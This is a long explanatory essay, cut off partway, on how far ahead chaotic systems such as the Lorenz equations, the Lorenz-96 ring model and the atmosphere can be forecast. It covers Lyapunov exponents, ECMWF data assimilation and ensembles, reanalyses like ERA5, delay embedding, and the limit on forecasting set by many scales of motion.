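# How far ahead chaotic systems can be forecast, with few dimensions and with many, and why more data may not help

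## Forecasts, chaos and three kinds of data

A forecast uses what people know about a system now to work out what it will do later. Many systems follow fixed rules that involve no chance. The planets follow such rules, and the air does too, to a very good approximation. Yet astronomers can date an eclipse centuries ahead, while meteorologists can forecast individual storms no more than a week or two ahead. Much of this difference comes from chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting point grow until the forecast is worthless, even though the rules are fixed.

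In 1963 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz published the best-known example of a chaotic system. He was studying convection, the churning of a fluid heated from below, and reduced the equations to three variables, far fewer than a faithful approximation would need. Even this simple model never settled into a repeating pattern, and two runs from nearly the same start soon became very different. The practical question since then has been how far ahead anyone can forecast such a system. Whether more data would extend that range depends largely on the kind of data.

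### States, trajectories and attractors

The state of a system is the full set of numbers that describes it at one moment. A pendulum's state consists of two numbers, its angle and its speed. The sequence of states a system passes through is its trajectory. On a plot of the pendulum's angle against its speed, each swing traces a loop.

Friction makes the loop spiral inwards until the pendulum hangs still. That single resting state is the pendulum's attractor, the set of states to which a system settles and among which it then moves. A clock's pendulum, which the mechanism keeps pushing, settles onto the same loop whether its first push is small or large. Lorenz's three-variable model has a more complicated attractor. Its trajectory circles inside a bounded region for ever without coming to rest or repeating itself, and it traces out a two-lobed shape whose dimension is between that of a surface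 and that of a solid, and much closer to that of a surface.

### Chaos and the forecast horizon

Repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1, and dropping any whole-number part each time, produces chaos without any randomness. Starting from 0.370, the sequence runs 0.740, 0.480, 0.960, 0.920, 0.840, 0.680, 0.360. Starting from 0.371, it runs 0.742, 0.484, 0.968, 0.936, 0.872, 0.744, 0.488. The gap doubles at every step, from 0.001 at the start to 0.128 after seven steps, and one step later the sequences are at 0.720 and 0.976. Dropping the whole-number part matters because plain doubling also separates neighbours, but the numbers grow towards infinity. In a chaotic system, nearby states separate exponentially on average but stay within bounds, so trajectories keep folding back among one another.

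The Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which a very small error grows. If the exponent is λ, the error multiplies by e^(λt) in time t. For the doubling rule, λ is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69 per step. A system with many variables has one exponent for each, some of them negative, but almost any small error ends up growing at the rate of the largest, which is usually the one meant by "the Lyapunov exponent". Its size varies widely between systems. Errors in the tumbling of Saturn's moon Hyperion grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) in some 36 days, while errors in the positions of the planets take about five million years to grow as much, so eclipse tables work even though the solar system is chaotic. The exponent is an average, and errors may grow fast in one part of the attractor and slowly in another.

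The forecast horizon is the lead time at which the error, starting from a given size, reaches a stated tolerance. In the doubling game, a starting error of 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.1 give a horizon of six steps, because the error exceeds the tolerance on the seventh. As long as both errors are small, the horizon is roughly the logarithm of the ratio of the tolerance to the starting error, divided by λ. The same system therefore has different horizons for different tolerances and starting errors. For example, a forecast of the hour at which rain will reach an airfield has a much shorter horizon than a forecast of whether next week will be cold.

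In the doubling game, knowing the starting value precisely enough extends the forecast horizon as far as one likes. Researchers disagree about whether the same is true of the atmosphere. If it is not, atmospheric forecasts cannot go beyond a finite horizon, called the predictability limit, however small the starting error.

### Variables and dimension

How hard it is to forecast a system from past records depends on the attractor dimension, which counts how many independent directions the attractor fills, rather than on the number of variables. The dimension can be measured from the share of a long record that lies within a small distance of a chosen state on the attractor. When that distance is halved, the share falls to a half if the attractor is a line, a quarter if it is a surface and an eighth if it is a solid. In general, the share shrinks as distance^D, where D is the dimension. D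 need not be a whole number.

Baldovin, Cecconi and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Data in Model Building and Prediction*, measured the attractor dimension D for a model that Lorenz proposed in 1996. Its variables sit in a ring, like readings of some weather quantity at points along a circle of latitude. Each variable is driven by a constant force, reduced by damping and influenced by adjacent variables. D was about 6.6 with 20 variables and about 3.1 with 21, with everything else the same. Halving the distance within which near neighbours are counted therefore leaves about one in 97 of them in the 20-variable system and one in nine in the 21-variable system. Dimension normally rises with the number of variables, and the fall here is a quirk of this model, but the example shows that the number of variables and the attractor dimension are not the same thing.

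Baldovin and colleagues also studied a version with 55 variables. Five are slow, and each is coupled to ten others that move ten times faster and are between 20 and 100 times smaller. The attractor of the whole system has a dimension of about 10, but the dimension appears to be about 3 if one ignores differences smaller than the fast motions. This apparent value is the effective dimension, and it depends on the size of the differences one ignores.

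The formula for the horizon does not include dimension. Two systems with the same Lyapunov exponent but very different dimensions have the same horizon if the forecaster knows the laws of both and measures both equally well. Dimension matters when the forecaster does not know the laws and must look for a past state close to the present one, because such states become rare very quickly as D rises.

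### How a weather forecast is made

Weather forecasting tests these ideas every day. At the turn of the twentieth century, Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed treating it as a physics problem, in which forecasters measure the current state of the atmosphere and then solve the governing equations forward in time (Bauer, 2015). The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that runs one of the leading global forecasts, still follows these steps in that order.

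The first kind of data is observations. According to ECMWF's *From space to forecast*, the centre receives around 800 million a day and, after quality control, makes about 60 million available to its forecasting system. Most come from some 90 satellite instruments, which measure radiation rather than measuring temperature or wind directly. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys supply fewer readings, but forecasters use them to calibrate the satellites.

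Even these numbers fall far short of describing the state. ECMWF's grid has a spacing of about 9 km and 137 levels, or roughly 860 million points, each of which needs a temperature, a humidity and a wind. A 12-hour cycle brings in just over 20 million observations, according to *GraphDOP* (2024), a paper on forecasting directly from observations. The observations are unevenly spread and contain errors.

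Data assimilation fills the gap. It combines new observations with a short forecast from the previous cycle, which carries forward information from earlier observations, and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Suppose the short forecast gives 10 degrees for a town and a thermometer there reads 13. If the forecast's error variance is half the thermometer's, the best estimate is 11. ECMWF does this for the whole globe at once using four-dimensional variational assimilation, or 4D-Var. The computer runs the model over a 12-hour window and calculates what every instrument would have read if the run were correct. It then compares these values with the real readings, adjusts the state at the start of the window, and repeats until the run fits the observations as closely as the uncertainties warrant. It also estimates the instruments' biases in the same process. ECMWF's *Fact sheet*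 on data assimilation credits the introduction of 4D-Var in 1997 with a quick and dramatic improvement in forecasts.

Meteorologists call the resulting estimate of the initial state the analysis. Chaos then magnifies the error that remains in it.

A forecast model steps the initial state forward in time. A physics-based model does this by solving the equations of the atmosphere numerically, with approximate formulas for processes too small for the grid, such as individual clouds. A learned model is a neural network trained on past weather to make the same step. ECMWF began running its learned model, the AIFS, operationally on 25 February 2025 alongside its physics-based one. Dance (2025) notes that the AIFS beats the best physics-based models on several measures of accuracy and runs much faster, but that both kinds still need data assimilation to supply the initial state. The same error in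 that state therefore carries into both kinds of forecast.

A single run cannot show how far that error will have spread by next week, so forecasters make an ensemble, which is a set of runs from slightly different starts. ECMWF has produced one since 1992. ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble* describes its present form, a control run from the best estimate of the initial state plus 50 others with small changes to that state and to the model's physics. All 51 runs use the 9 km grid and reach 15 days ahead. If they stay close together, errors are growing slowly that week and the forecaster can be confident, but if they spread apart, the forecast should be given as a probability. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on ensembles explains that such forecasts can be tested by checking whether temperatures given a 70% chance occur 70% of the time.

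### Scoring a forecast

The last step is verification. Some days later, forecasters compare each forecast with the analysis for the day it predicted, mostly using two scores. The simpler is root-mean-square error. To compute it, they square the difference between forecast and analysis at every grid point, average the squares over the area, and take the square root. The error is in the units of the forecast, degrees or metres, and lower is better.

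Anomaly correlation subtracts the normal value for the place and season from both the forecast and the analysis, then correlates what is left. Without the subtraction, a forecast would score higher just for having the tropics warmer than the poles. A value of 1 is perfect and 0 is worthless. Forecasters conventionally take 0.6 as the threshold below which the forecast positions of highs, lows and fronts are no longer useful. This threshold is based on experience, not theory.

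The two scores are closely related. If forecast departures from normal are typically as large as real ones, of size A, and if r is the anomaly correlation, then (leaving aside any average bias)

root-mean-square error = A × √(2(1 − r)).

At r = 0.5 the error equals A, the same as if one forecast average weather every day. At r = 0 it reaches 1.41 A and stops growing, because the forecast is then no closer to the real weather than a day drawn at random from the same season. ECMWF (2015), an older user guide, calls this the error saturation level. A realistic forecast that has lost all its skill therefore has an error 41% larger than a forecast of average weather.

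A model whose weather is too smooth will have a lower root-mean-square error than one with storms of the right strength in slightly wrong places. Averaging an ensemble lowers the error in the same way, because it removes the small features on which the runs disagree. ECMWF reports that the anomaly correlation typically drops to 0.6 at around day 8 or 9 for the control run and at around day 10 for the ensemble mean. The extra day or so is real skill by this measure, but the mean is a blurred map of a kind that the atmosphere never produces. If a new method is claimed to forecast further ahead, its forecasts need checking for this blur.

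### The record of past weather

Forecast centres keep their old analyses, but these make a poor record of past weather because the centres often upgrade the system that produces them, and a jump in the data may only reflect an upgrade. A reanalysis avoids this by running one fixed assimilation system over the old observations.

ECMWF's ERA5 is the most widely used reanalysis. *The ERA5 global reanalysis* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2020) describes how it applies the 2016 forecasting system throughout, in 12-hour windows, and gives the state of the atmosphere for every hour on a 31 km grid. The record now goes back to 1940 and contains about three-quarters of a million hourly states, although each differs little from the one before. According to ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026), most of the learned weather models now available were trained on it.

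ERA5 is a reconstruction, and its model fills in where observations are sparse. It uses a fixed system throughout, but changes in the observing network can still create spurious trends. Climate Data Guide's *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis* lists such trends, mainly high in the stratosphere and above, and small jumps in near-surface wind at two fixed hours of the day, when one assimilation window ends and the next begins. The grid also smooths out extremes. When the windstorm Egon crossed the Channel in January 2017, the strongest measured gust was 40.6 metres per second, but ERA5 has 32.7. ERA6, the successor now in production, has 38.7 on a 14 km grid, according to *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* by Hersbach, Bell and colleagues.

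### Three kinds of added data

In the ring model, with its five slow and fifty fast variables, "more data" can mean three distinct things. A forecaster could measure the present values more accurately or more completely, store a longer history, or start storing the fast variables as well as the slow ones.

More observations of the present, such as those from a new weather satellite or more balloons over an empty ocean, reduce the error in the initial state. If the forecaster already knows the system's exact laws, almost no other kind of data helps. Baldovin and colleagues point out that the system's past evolution then adds little to the prediction.

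A longer record improves knowledge of the rule, which matters most when forecasters must infer the rule from examples, whether by searching for similar past states or by training a network. A longer record does not correct a faulty measurement of the current state.

Training on finer data could supply motions that coarser data misses. A thunderstorm leaves only a blurred trace on a 31 km grid, so a network trained on those fields has no data on the storm itself. But finer detail also adds variables and can raise the system's dimension. Going from 31 km to 14 km multiplies the number of columns of air by about five, and in the ring model the fast variables raise the dimension from about 3 to about 10.

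Real projects tend to combine these kinds of data. ERA6 will be finer than ERA5 and will include satellite data that ERA5 lacked, but it is not due to cover a longer period. ECMWF has so far committed to starting it in 1950, whereas ERA5 starts in 1940. Initial states can also improve without new observations. Forecasts run from ERA5 keep their skill for up to a day longer than those from its predecessor, ERA-Interim. Hersbach and colleagues attribute this to a better model and above all to better initial states, which owe much to ten years of work on the assimilation method as well as to added data. A gain in skill after a change of dataset is therefore not enough to identify which kind of data produced it.

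Researchers differ over which of these errors stops a forecast. Some argue that greater precision extends a forecast only slowly, because each extra day requires the starting error to shrink by the same factor again. Others argue that a system with many scales of motion has a fixed limit, because errors in the smallest and fastest motions spread to the largest within a finite time, however small the errors were. Some also hold that when the attractor dimension is high, a record cannot replace the laws, because no state in it will be close enough to the present one. Others think a trained model does not need the past to repeat, because it can learn the rule from the record and apply it to states the record does not contain.

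## The view that better measurement buys longer forecasts, at a rising price

The most hopeful view of chaos is that any forecast is possible in principle if the forecaster can measure the starting point accurately enough. This view began when rounding a starting value changed a computer forecast. It comes from systems with few variables, where anyone with a computer can check it.

### Lorenz's rounded numbers

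In the 1950s some meteorologists hoped to forecast with linear formulas fitted to past records. A formula might predict tomorrow's temperature in New York as a constant, plus another constant times today's temperature in Chicago, plus similar terms. In *The Essence of Chaos*, Lorenz (2005) recalled doubting that such formulas could do as well as any other method. To test them, he planned to generate artificial weather from a simple nonlinear model, treat it as real data, and see how well linear formulas predicted it. The test needed weather that never repeated, because a formula can forecast a repeating cycle perfectly by copying the previous cycle. After many failures he found a twelve-variable model whose weather did not repeat, and the linear forecasts of it were far from perfect.

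Lorenz wanted to see part of a run in more detail, so he stopped the computer, typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout and restarted it. An hour later the machine had simulated about two months, and the new weather looked nothing like the old. The printout gave only three decimal places, while the computer worked with more. The rounding errors had doubled about every four days until they dominated the results. Ten doublings take forty days and multiply an error by about a thousand, which is enough to carry it from the fourth decimal place to the first. Meteorologists now call two runs of one model from slightly different starts a twin experiment, and Lorenz had made one by accident. He saw at once that if the real atmosphere behaved like the model, long-range forecasting would be impossible, since nobody measures wind or temperature to three decimal places.

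Lorenz wanted a simpler system that would show exactly what was happening. He found it in 1961 on a visit to the meteorologist Barry Saltzman, who was solving seven equations for convection and had one solution that did not settle down. Four of the seven variables soon became very small, so Lorenz kept the other three. He later called the find lucky, partly because Saltzman had chosen a constant suited to water. With the value suited to air, the three equations would have produced a repeating cycle.

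### The three equations

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, gave the system as

dX/dt = σ(Y − X)

dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

X is the strength of the overturning motion, and its sign shows which way the fluid turns. Y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents, and Z measures how far the temperature departs from a steady change with height. The constant σ is the ratio of the fluid's viscosity to its thermal conductivity, b depends on the shape of the convection cells, and r is the strength of the heating, scaled so that convection starts at r = 1. Lorenz set σ = 10, b = 8/3 and r = 28. The unit of time depends on the fluid and the depth of the layer.

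At these values steady overturning is possible but unstable. The trajectory circles one steady state in widening loops, each lasting about 0.7 time units, until it gets too far away and crosses over to circle the other. The number of loops before each crossing varies irregularly.

Meanwhile any small block of starting states shrinks in volume about 14,000-fold per loop. The flow stretches the block in one direction while flattening it in another, so it does not shrink to a point. Sprott (2005), in *Lyapunov Exponent Spectrum Software*, calculated the three Lyapunov exponents as 0.906, 0 and −14.57. The positive exponent is the rate of stretching, the negative one is the rate of flattening, and their sum is the exponential rate at which volume changes. Viswanath (2004) computed the attractor's dimension as about 2.063.

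Lorenz also proved that, in a system that stays within bounds, a trajectory that keeps returning close to its earlier states without ever repeating must be unstable, so neighbouring trajectories do not stay close to it. He concluded that no method could forecast the atmosphere's sufficiently distant future unless its present state were known exactly. He left open how distant that was, writing that it could be "a few days or a few centuries".

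### The horizon formula

The exponent gives a way to answer that question for any system whose exponent is known. Let δ be the starting error, Δ the tolerance and λ the largest Lyapunov exponent. While the error is small it grows as δe^(λt), so the forecast stops being good enough at the time T when

δe^(λT) = Δ.

Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives the forecast horizon,

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

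Because of the logarithm, more precise measurement extends the forecast horizon only a little. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues observe in *Predictability* that the horizon depends mainly on λ and only very weakly on δ and Δ.

For the Lorenz equations, λ is about 0.906 per time unit. The University of Warwick lecture notes *Complexity and Chaos in Dynamical Systems* give 0.9, based on two runs that start 10⁻¹⁵ apart. Suppose the largest acceptable error is 1, when X swings between roughly −20 and 20.

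| Starting error | Horizon in time units | Loops round the attractor |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 7.6 | 11 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 15.3 | 22 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 22.9 | 33 |
| 10⁻¹² | 30.5 | 44 |

Each thousandfold gain in precision extends the forecast by 7.6 time units, however precise the measurement already was, because the smaller error takes that long to grow to the size of the old one. Relaxing the tolerance helps just as little, since accepting errors ten times as large adds only 2.5 time units.

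Each equal extension of a forecast requires multiplying the precision of the measurement by the same factor. If a forecaster improves a measurement by averaging independent readings, the error falls with the square root of their number. Forecasting 7.6 time units further then takes a million times as many readings, and another 7.6 takes a million times as many again. Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues (2012) note in *The prediction of future from the past* that errors in systems without chaos grow only as a power of time. If the error grows in proportion to time, a thousandfold gain in precision makes the forecast horizon a thousand times longer.

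The same formula gives the starting precision needed for a forecast of a chosen length. Forecasting the Lorenz equations for fifty time units, with a tolerance of 1, requires a starting error of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Smith (2000), in *Disentangling Uncertainty and Error*, concludes that chaos itself places no restriction on predictability, since with a perfect model one can always calculate the starting accuracy that a given forecast requires. This is compatible with Lorenz's conclusion, though it seems to contradict it. Any fixed starting error limits how far ahead we can forecast, but a small enough error allows a forecast of any chosen length. The hopeful view relies on the second fact, but in practice the required error soon becomes absurdly small.

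### A ball among pins

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, applies the same reasoning to a ball bouncing between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. Suppose two balls travel on parallel lines a tiny distance δ apart towards a disk of radius R. They strike it at points separated by an angle of at least δ/R, so they bounce off in directions that differ by at least 2δ/R. After crossing a gap of length L to the next disk, they are at least 2Lδ/R apart. With disks 2 cm in radius and gaps of 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold at every bounce.

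An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, therefore reaches 2.4 cm after twelve bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball might hit the centre of a disk while the other missed it. With a launcher accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre, the forecast would last about six bounces. Making the launcher ten thousand times more accurate, to the size of an atom, would add only six more.

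Heninger concluded that even an arbitrarily intelligent forecaster with arbitrarily good equipment could forecast at most twelve bounces. A superintelligence might beat people at forecasting the eighth bounce by building better cameras or machining the parts more exactly, but not by thinking harder. The starting error limits the forecast, and Heninger argued that quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. But for a steel ball of about 80 grams, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle alone allows an error roughly ten million times smaller. The jostling of the atoms in the ball and the disks is a better reason to put the minimum error near the size of an atom. Even if the error could be ten million times smaller, the forecast would extend by only about ten bounces.

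Good pinball players exist, as Heninger acknowledged, and they succeed by avoiding the chaos. They catch the ball on the flippers and aim it up a ramp that brings it back to them. A reader of the forum copy of *You can't predict a game of pinball* commented that being able to control events reduces the need for long forecasts. In terms of the formula, a player who catches the ball starts again with a small error and only has to forecast as far as the next catch. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also accepts the limit on forecasting but denies that it would stop a very capable AI from outsmarting people. Neither reply disputes the forecast horizon for someone who can only watch.

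### Where the formula fails

Cecconi and colleagues warn that the formula strictly holds only when both δ and Δ are very small, and a tolerance of 1 in the Lorenz system is already rather large for that condition. Two trajectories on a bounded attractor cannot separate forever, so the error grows more slowly as it approaches the size of the attractor. In some systems the growth rate also changes well before that, and *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* replaces the single exponent with one that depends on the size of the error.

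Even tiny errors also grow at different rates across the attractor. Smith, Ziehmann and Fraedrich (1999), in *Uncertainty dynamics and predictability in chaotic systems*, followed such errors from some 65,000 starting points on the Lorenz attractor. Some doubled in less than 0.15 time units, and a few took more than 4. If growth were uniform, every error would double in 0.77 time units.

They also proved that the attractor has a region in which every tiny error shrinks, whatever its direction. The proof is short. Let u, v and w be small errors in X, Y and Z. From the three equations, half the squared length of the error changes at the rate

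−10u² − v² − (8/3)w² + (38 − Z)uv + Yuw.

The first three terms always reduce the error. The other two can increase it, but they are zero where Z = 38 and Y = 0, and near that point they are too small to outweigh the first three. The region where the error must shrink runs along Y = 0 from Z of about 32 to about 44, which is high on the trajectory's loops. If an error has not doubled when the trajectory enters this region, it cannot double until the trajectory leaves. Errors therefore grow in bursts, and many quadruple very soon after they double.

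*Time-Lagged Recurrence* (2024) found that predictability at short lead times is low where the trajectory switches between lobes. A small error there determines which lobe comes next and therefore which way the fluid turns.

Because of this unevenness, the exponent is a poor guide to any single short forecast. Smith and colleagues found that errors on the Lorenz attractor take longer to double, on average, than the exponent implies, but less time to quadruple. *Prediction Errors and Local Lyapunov Exponents* describes relying on the largest exponent alone as potentially misleading and inaccurate. The formula does better when the starting error is tiny and the forecast long, because a trajectory that makes many loops passes through regions of both slow and fast error growth, so its growth rate approaches the average. A thousandfold gain in precision still extends the forecast by about 7.6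 time units on average, though the extension may be longer or shorter on a given occasion.

### Learning the rule from a record

So far the forecaster has known the equations, but Lorenz showed in the 1963 paper that this is not essential with few dimensions. He noted the peak value of Z on each loop and plotted each peak against the one before. The points fell on a single curve with a sharp summit, so each peak determined the next. In his printout a peak of 37.1 led to one of 39.6, and a peak of 42.3 to one of 35.7. Whenever a peak exceeded about 38.5, the trajectory crossed to the other lobe. Lorenz pointed out that someone who knew nothing of the equations could use this curve to forecast the next peak, and then the one after. But the curve is steeper than 45 degrees everywhere, so even a forecaster who has the curve will find that any error in the first peak grows with each reading.

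Lorenz's curve needed only one of the three variables, because the past values of one variable contain information about the others. The first Lorenz equation gives Y = X + (dX/dt)/10, so X and its rate of change determine Y. The second then gives Z = 28 − (Y + dY/dt)/X, as long as X is not zero. A long enough stretch of X alone therefore determines the whole state.

Delay embedding makes use of this without any equations. The physicist Norman Packard and colleagues proposed it in 1980, and the Dutch mathematician Floris Takens proved in 1981 why it works. Garland and Bradley (2015), in *Prediction in Projection*, set out the procedure, which in outline is this:

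1. Record one quantity x at regular intervals.
2. Choose a delay τ and a number m, and for each moment t form the list x(t), x(t − τ), and so on, up to m values.
3. Treat each list as a point in a space of m dimensions. As time passes, the points trace out a trajectory.
4. Take the list for the present moment and find the closest list in the record.
5. Look up what x did next on that earlier occasion, and use it as the forecast.
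6. To go further, add the forecast to the record as if it were a reading and repeat.

Takens proved that, under general conditions, the trajectory in step 3 is a smoothly distorted copy of the real attractor. Each list then corresponds to exactly one state, so the present list determines the future. The proof requires smooth laws, a smooth measurement that does not happen to hide part of the state, and enough values in each list. Later work reduced the required number of values to more than twice the attractor's dimension. For the Lorenz system that means more than 4.1, so five are enough.

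Real data make it harder to choose the delay τ and the number of values m. If the delay is too short, successive values are nearly equal and noise hides their differences. If it is too long, chaos leaves them almost unrelated. Garland and Bradley make a common choice, the delay at which the information one reading gives about the other reaches its first minimum. They then increase m until adding another value separates few of the points that had looked like neighbours.

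Popovich (2026), in *Contraction versus Recurrence*, worked through the Lorenz case using only X, in lists of five values 0.16 time units apart. The wait for a past list close to the present one was 222 steps of 0.02 time units. Popovich then twice halved the distance that counted as close, and the wait rose to 607 steps and then 1,636, about 2.7 times longer each time. For very small distances, theory predicts about four times, since the attractor is nearly a surface. Either way, a fairly short record contains good matches.

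### Forecasts of real series

Copying a single neighbour wastes information. In 1987 the physicists J. Doyne Farmer and John Sidorowich fitted a local rule to several neighbours, in effect learning the law piece by piece. They forecast a standard chaotic equation and laboratory measurements of convection and of fluid between rotating cylinders. In 1990 the ecologists George Sugihara and Robert May turned the method into a test for chaos. Forecasts of a chaotic series from its own past should be good at first and get worse with lead time, while forecasts of a regular cycle plus random noise should be about equally good at all lead times. Sugihara and May found the chaotic pattern in measles cases and the noisy cycle in chickenpox.

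One of the best-known test series, from a forecasting competition at the Santa Fe Institute, records the fluctuating intensity of a far-infrared laser. Garland and Bradley built a forecast model on the first 90% of the series and predicted the rest one step at a time, updating the model with each new reading. The average error was 0.117 of the typical step-to-step change in the series, about 8.5 times smaller than the error from assuming no change and about 6.5 times smaller than that of a standard linear method. With lists of only two values, too few to satisfy the theorem, the error was still only 0.148, and a better delay between the values reduced it to 0.119. Short forecasts therefore don't need to meet the theorem's condition, although Garland and Bradley expected the shortened lists to cause trouble at longer lead times.

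A low dimension estimated from a record is, by itself, weak evidence that the record follows a simple rule. Popovich therefore also tested whether the past of a series helps to forecast it, by comparing the series with scrambled copies that kept the strength of every frequency but destroyed any rule linking one moment to the next. For the laser, with 10,093 readings and an estimated dimension of 2.01, forecasts of the scrambled copies had errors about 3.9 times as large as forecasts of the original. For 3,330 months of sunspot counts, the ratio was only 1.2, even though a naive calculation gave a dimension of 2.26. The laser has a simple rule that a forecaster can learn, but the test found almost no sign of one in the sunspot counts.

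### What more data buy in a small system

The formula also gives the gain from a longer record. In a noise-free record with N entries, the distance to the nearest past state shrinks as N^(−1/D), where D is the attractor dimension. For the Lorenz system, a record a thousand times longer brings the nearest match about 28 times closer, which adds 3.7 time units to a forecast that copies what followed that match. Fitting a straight-line rule to several neighbours does better, because the remaining error comes from curvature and falls as the square of the distance. The same extra record then cuts the error about 800-fold and adds about 7.4 time units, nearly as much as a thousandfold better measurement would add if the law were known. These gains shrink as D rises.

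Once the error in the learned rule is well below the error in the present measurement, the horizon depends almost entirely on the measurement, and further history adds almost nothing. Popovich similarly notes that faster ways to estimate the state reach a given precision sooner but don't extend the horizon for that precision. Better measurement keeps extending the horizon after a longer record stops helping, but every additional 7.6 time units still requires a thousandfold more precise measurement. Recording in finer detail doesn't help here, because the Lorenz equations contain no smaller or faster motions to capture.

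## The view that many scales of motion set a limit no measurement can pass

Unlike the three Lorenz equations, the atmosphere has motions of every size, from the jet stream to the swirl behind a falling leaf, and a forecast model needs billions of variables to describe it. The number of variables has little effect on how fast errors grow. Small motions are also fast, which matters more, and Lorenz argued in 1969 that this limits how far ahead the weather can be predicted.

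### More dimensions at the same growth rate

In many systems that extend through space, a larger system has a higher attractor dimension but the same largest Lyapunov exponent. Tajima and Greenside (2001), in *Microextensive Chaos of a Spatially Extended System*, simulated the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes the wrinkling of flame fronts, among other things. As they lengthened the front from 79 to 93 units, the dimension rose steadily from about 15 to about 18, while the largest exponent barely changed. Earlier simulations had shown the same steady rise for fronts up to 400 units long, where the dimension reaches about 89.

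Distant parts of such a system hardly influence one another. Lengthening the front adds independent ways for it to vary, which raises the dimension, but errors in the added stretch double no faster than errors elsewhere.

The ring model that Lorenz proposed in 1996 behaves in the same way. In its one-scale form it has N variables, and each obeys

dXₖ/dt = (Xₖ₊₁ − Xₖ₋₂)Xₖ₋₁ − Xₖ + F

F is the constant force and −Xₖ is the damping. The product represents advection, the transport of heat, moisture and momentum by the wind, which Lorenz (1975) thought was the most important cause of unpredictability. One time unit corresponds to about five days of weather.

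Karimi and Paul (2009) found in *Extensive Chaos in the Lorenz-96 Model* that, with F = 10, the dimension rises by one for every 1.35 variables added to the ring. For 40 variables, *Stochastic Parameterization using Compressed Sensing* (2021) gives a dimension of 29.5 and a largest exponent of 2.31, so a small error doubles in about a day and a half. Gallavotti and Lucarini (2014) compared rings of 32 and 256 variables under a much stronger force in *Equivalence of Non-Equilibrium Ensembles and Representation of Friction in Turbulent Flows*. After they rescaled the numbering of the exponents, the two sets were nearly identical, and the largest exponent did not depend on the number of variables.

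By the horizon formula, a thousandfold gain in precision extends the forecast by 3.0 time units, or 15 days, whether the ring has 40 variables or 400, though the larger ring needs ten times as many instruments. The force affects the forecast much more than the number of variables does. Gallavotti and Lucarini found that the largest exponent grows roughly as F^(2/3), so errors grow about four times as fast when the force is eight times as strong.

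### Adding a faster scale

The two-scale form of the ring, with slow variables X and fast variables Y, has these equations:

dXₖ/dt = (Xₖ₊₁ − Xₖ₋₂)Xₖ₋₁ − Xₖ + F − (hc/b) × (sum of the Y attached to Xₖ)

dYⱼ/dt = cb(Yⱼ₋₁ − Yⱼ₊₂)Yⱼ₊₁ − cYⱼ + (hc/b)Xₖ

Here j numbers the fast variables in order around the whole ring, and Xₖ is the slow variable that Yⱼ belongs to. The constant c sets how much faster the Y variables change than the X variables, b sets how much smaller they are, and h sets how strongly the two groups affect each other. Lorenz used 36 slow variables with ten fast ones each, 396 variables in all, and set F = 10, c = 10, b = 10 and h = 1.

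Carlu, Ginelli and colleagues (2018) studied this system in *Lyapunov analysis of multiscale dynamics*, with a constant force added to the fast variables too. The dimension was about 0.7 per variable, which gives nearly 280 for Lorenz's 396 variables. The largest exponent was about 20, nearly nine times that of the one-scale ring with the same F. Tiny errors therefore double in about four hours, and a thousandfold gain in precision extends the formula's horizon by less than two days, compared with 15 days for the one-scale ring.

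However, that horizon applies to the fast variables. These stay small, so their errors soon stop growing, while errors in the slow variables keep growing at a slower rate. With the coupling h at a quarter of Lorenz's value, Carlu and colleagues found about 120 directions of error growth that substantially involve the slow variables, none with an exponent much above 2. An exponent of 20 therefore indicates how soon forecasts of the model's "thunderstorms" fail, but is little guide to how long its "weather systems" can be forecast.

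### Lorenz's argument of 1969

The ring has only one faster scale, but a turbulent fluid has a long series of them. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that two nearly identical states of such a fluid will, within a finite time, differ as much as two states chosen at random. He wrote that this time "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

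The argument starts from the time an eddy takes to turn over, which is about ℓ/u if the eddy has size ℓ and the wind differs by u across it. In turbulence, large eddies break up into smaller ones and pass their energy down at a steady rate. An eddy has energy of about u² per unit of mass and passes it on in about one turnover, so the rate is about u² ÷ (ℓ/u), or u³/ℓ. Since this rate is the same at every size, u is proportional to ℓ^(1/3) and the turnover time to ℓ^(2/3). An eddy half as large therefore turns over in 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63, of the time.

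Meteorologists usually describe the same relation with the energy spectrum, which gives the kinetic energy at each wavenumber k, the number of waves in a given distance. Small eddies have high wavenumbers. Speeds proportional to ℓ^(1/3) correspond to a spectrum proportional to k^(−5/3).

Now suppose that a forecaster knows the flow perfectly except for the eddies of size L/2ⁿ, where L is the size of the largest. After about one turnover of those small eddies, the error has spoiled the forecast of eddies twice as large. After one turnover of these, it has spoiled the next size up, and so on. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, credit this simple version to Douglas Lilly. If T₀ is the turnover time of the largest eddies, the error takes over the whole flow after

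T = T₀(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + … + 0.63ⁿ)

Each halving of the smallest known scale adds 0.63 times as much forecast time as the halving before, so the total never exceeds T₀/(1 − 0.63), or about 2.7T₀. In the other case in the table below, the spectrum is proportional to k^(−3) and the wind difference across an eddy is proportional to its size. Eddies of all sizes then turn over in the same time, so every halving adds a full T₀.

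| Size of the eddies where the error starts | Horizon with k^(−5/3), in units of T₀ | Horizon with k^(−3), in units of T₀ |
|---|---|---|
| L | 1.00 | 1 |
| L/2 | 1.63 | 2 |
| L/4 | 2.03 | 3 |
| L/8 | 2.28 | 4 |
| L/32 | 2.53 | 6 |
| L/1,024 | 2.69 | 11 |
| Vanishingly small | 2.70 | No limit |

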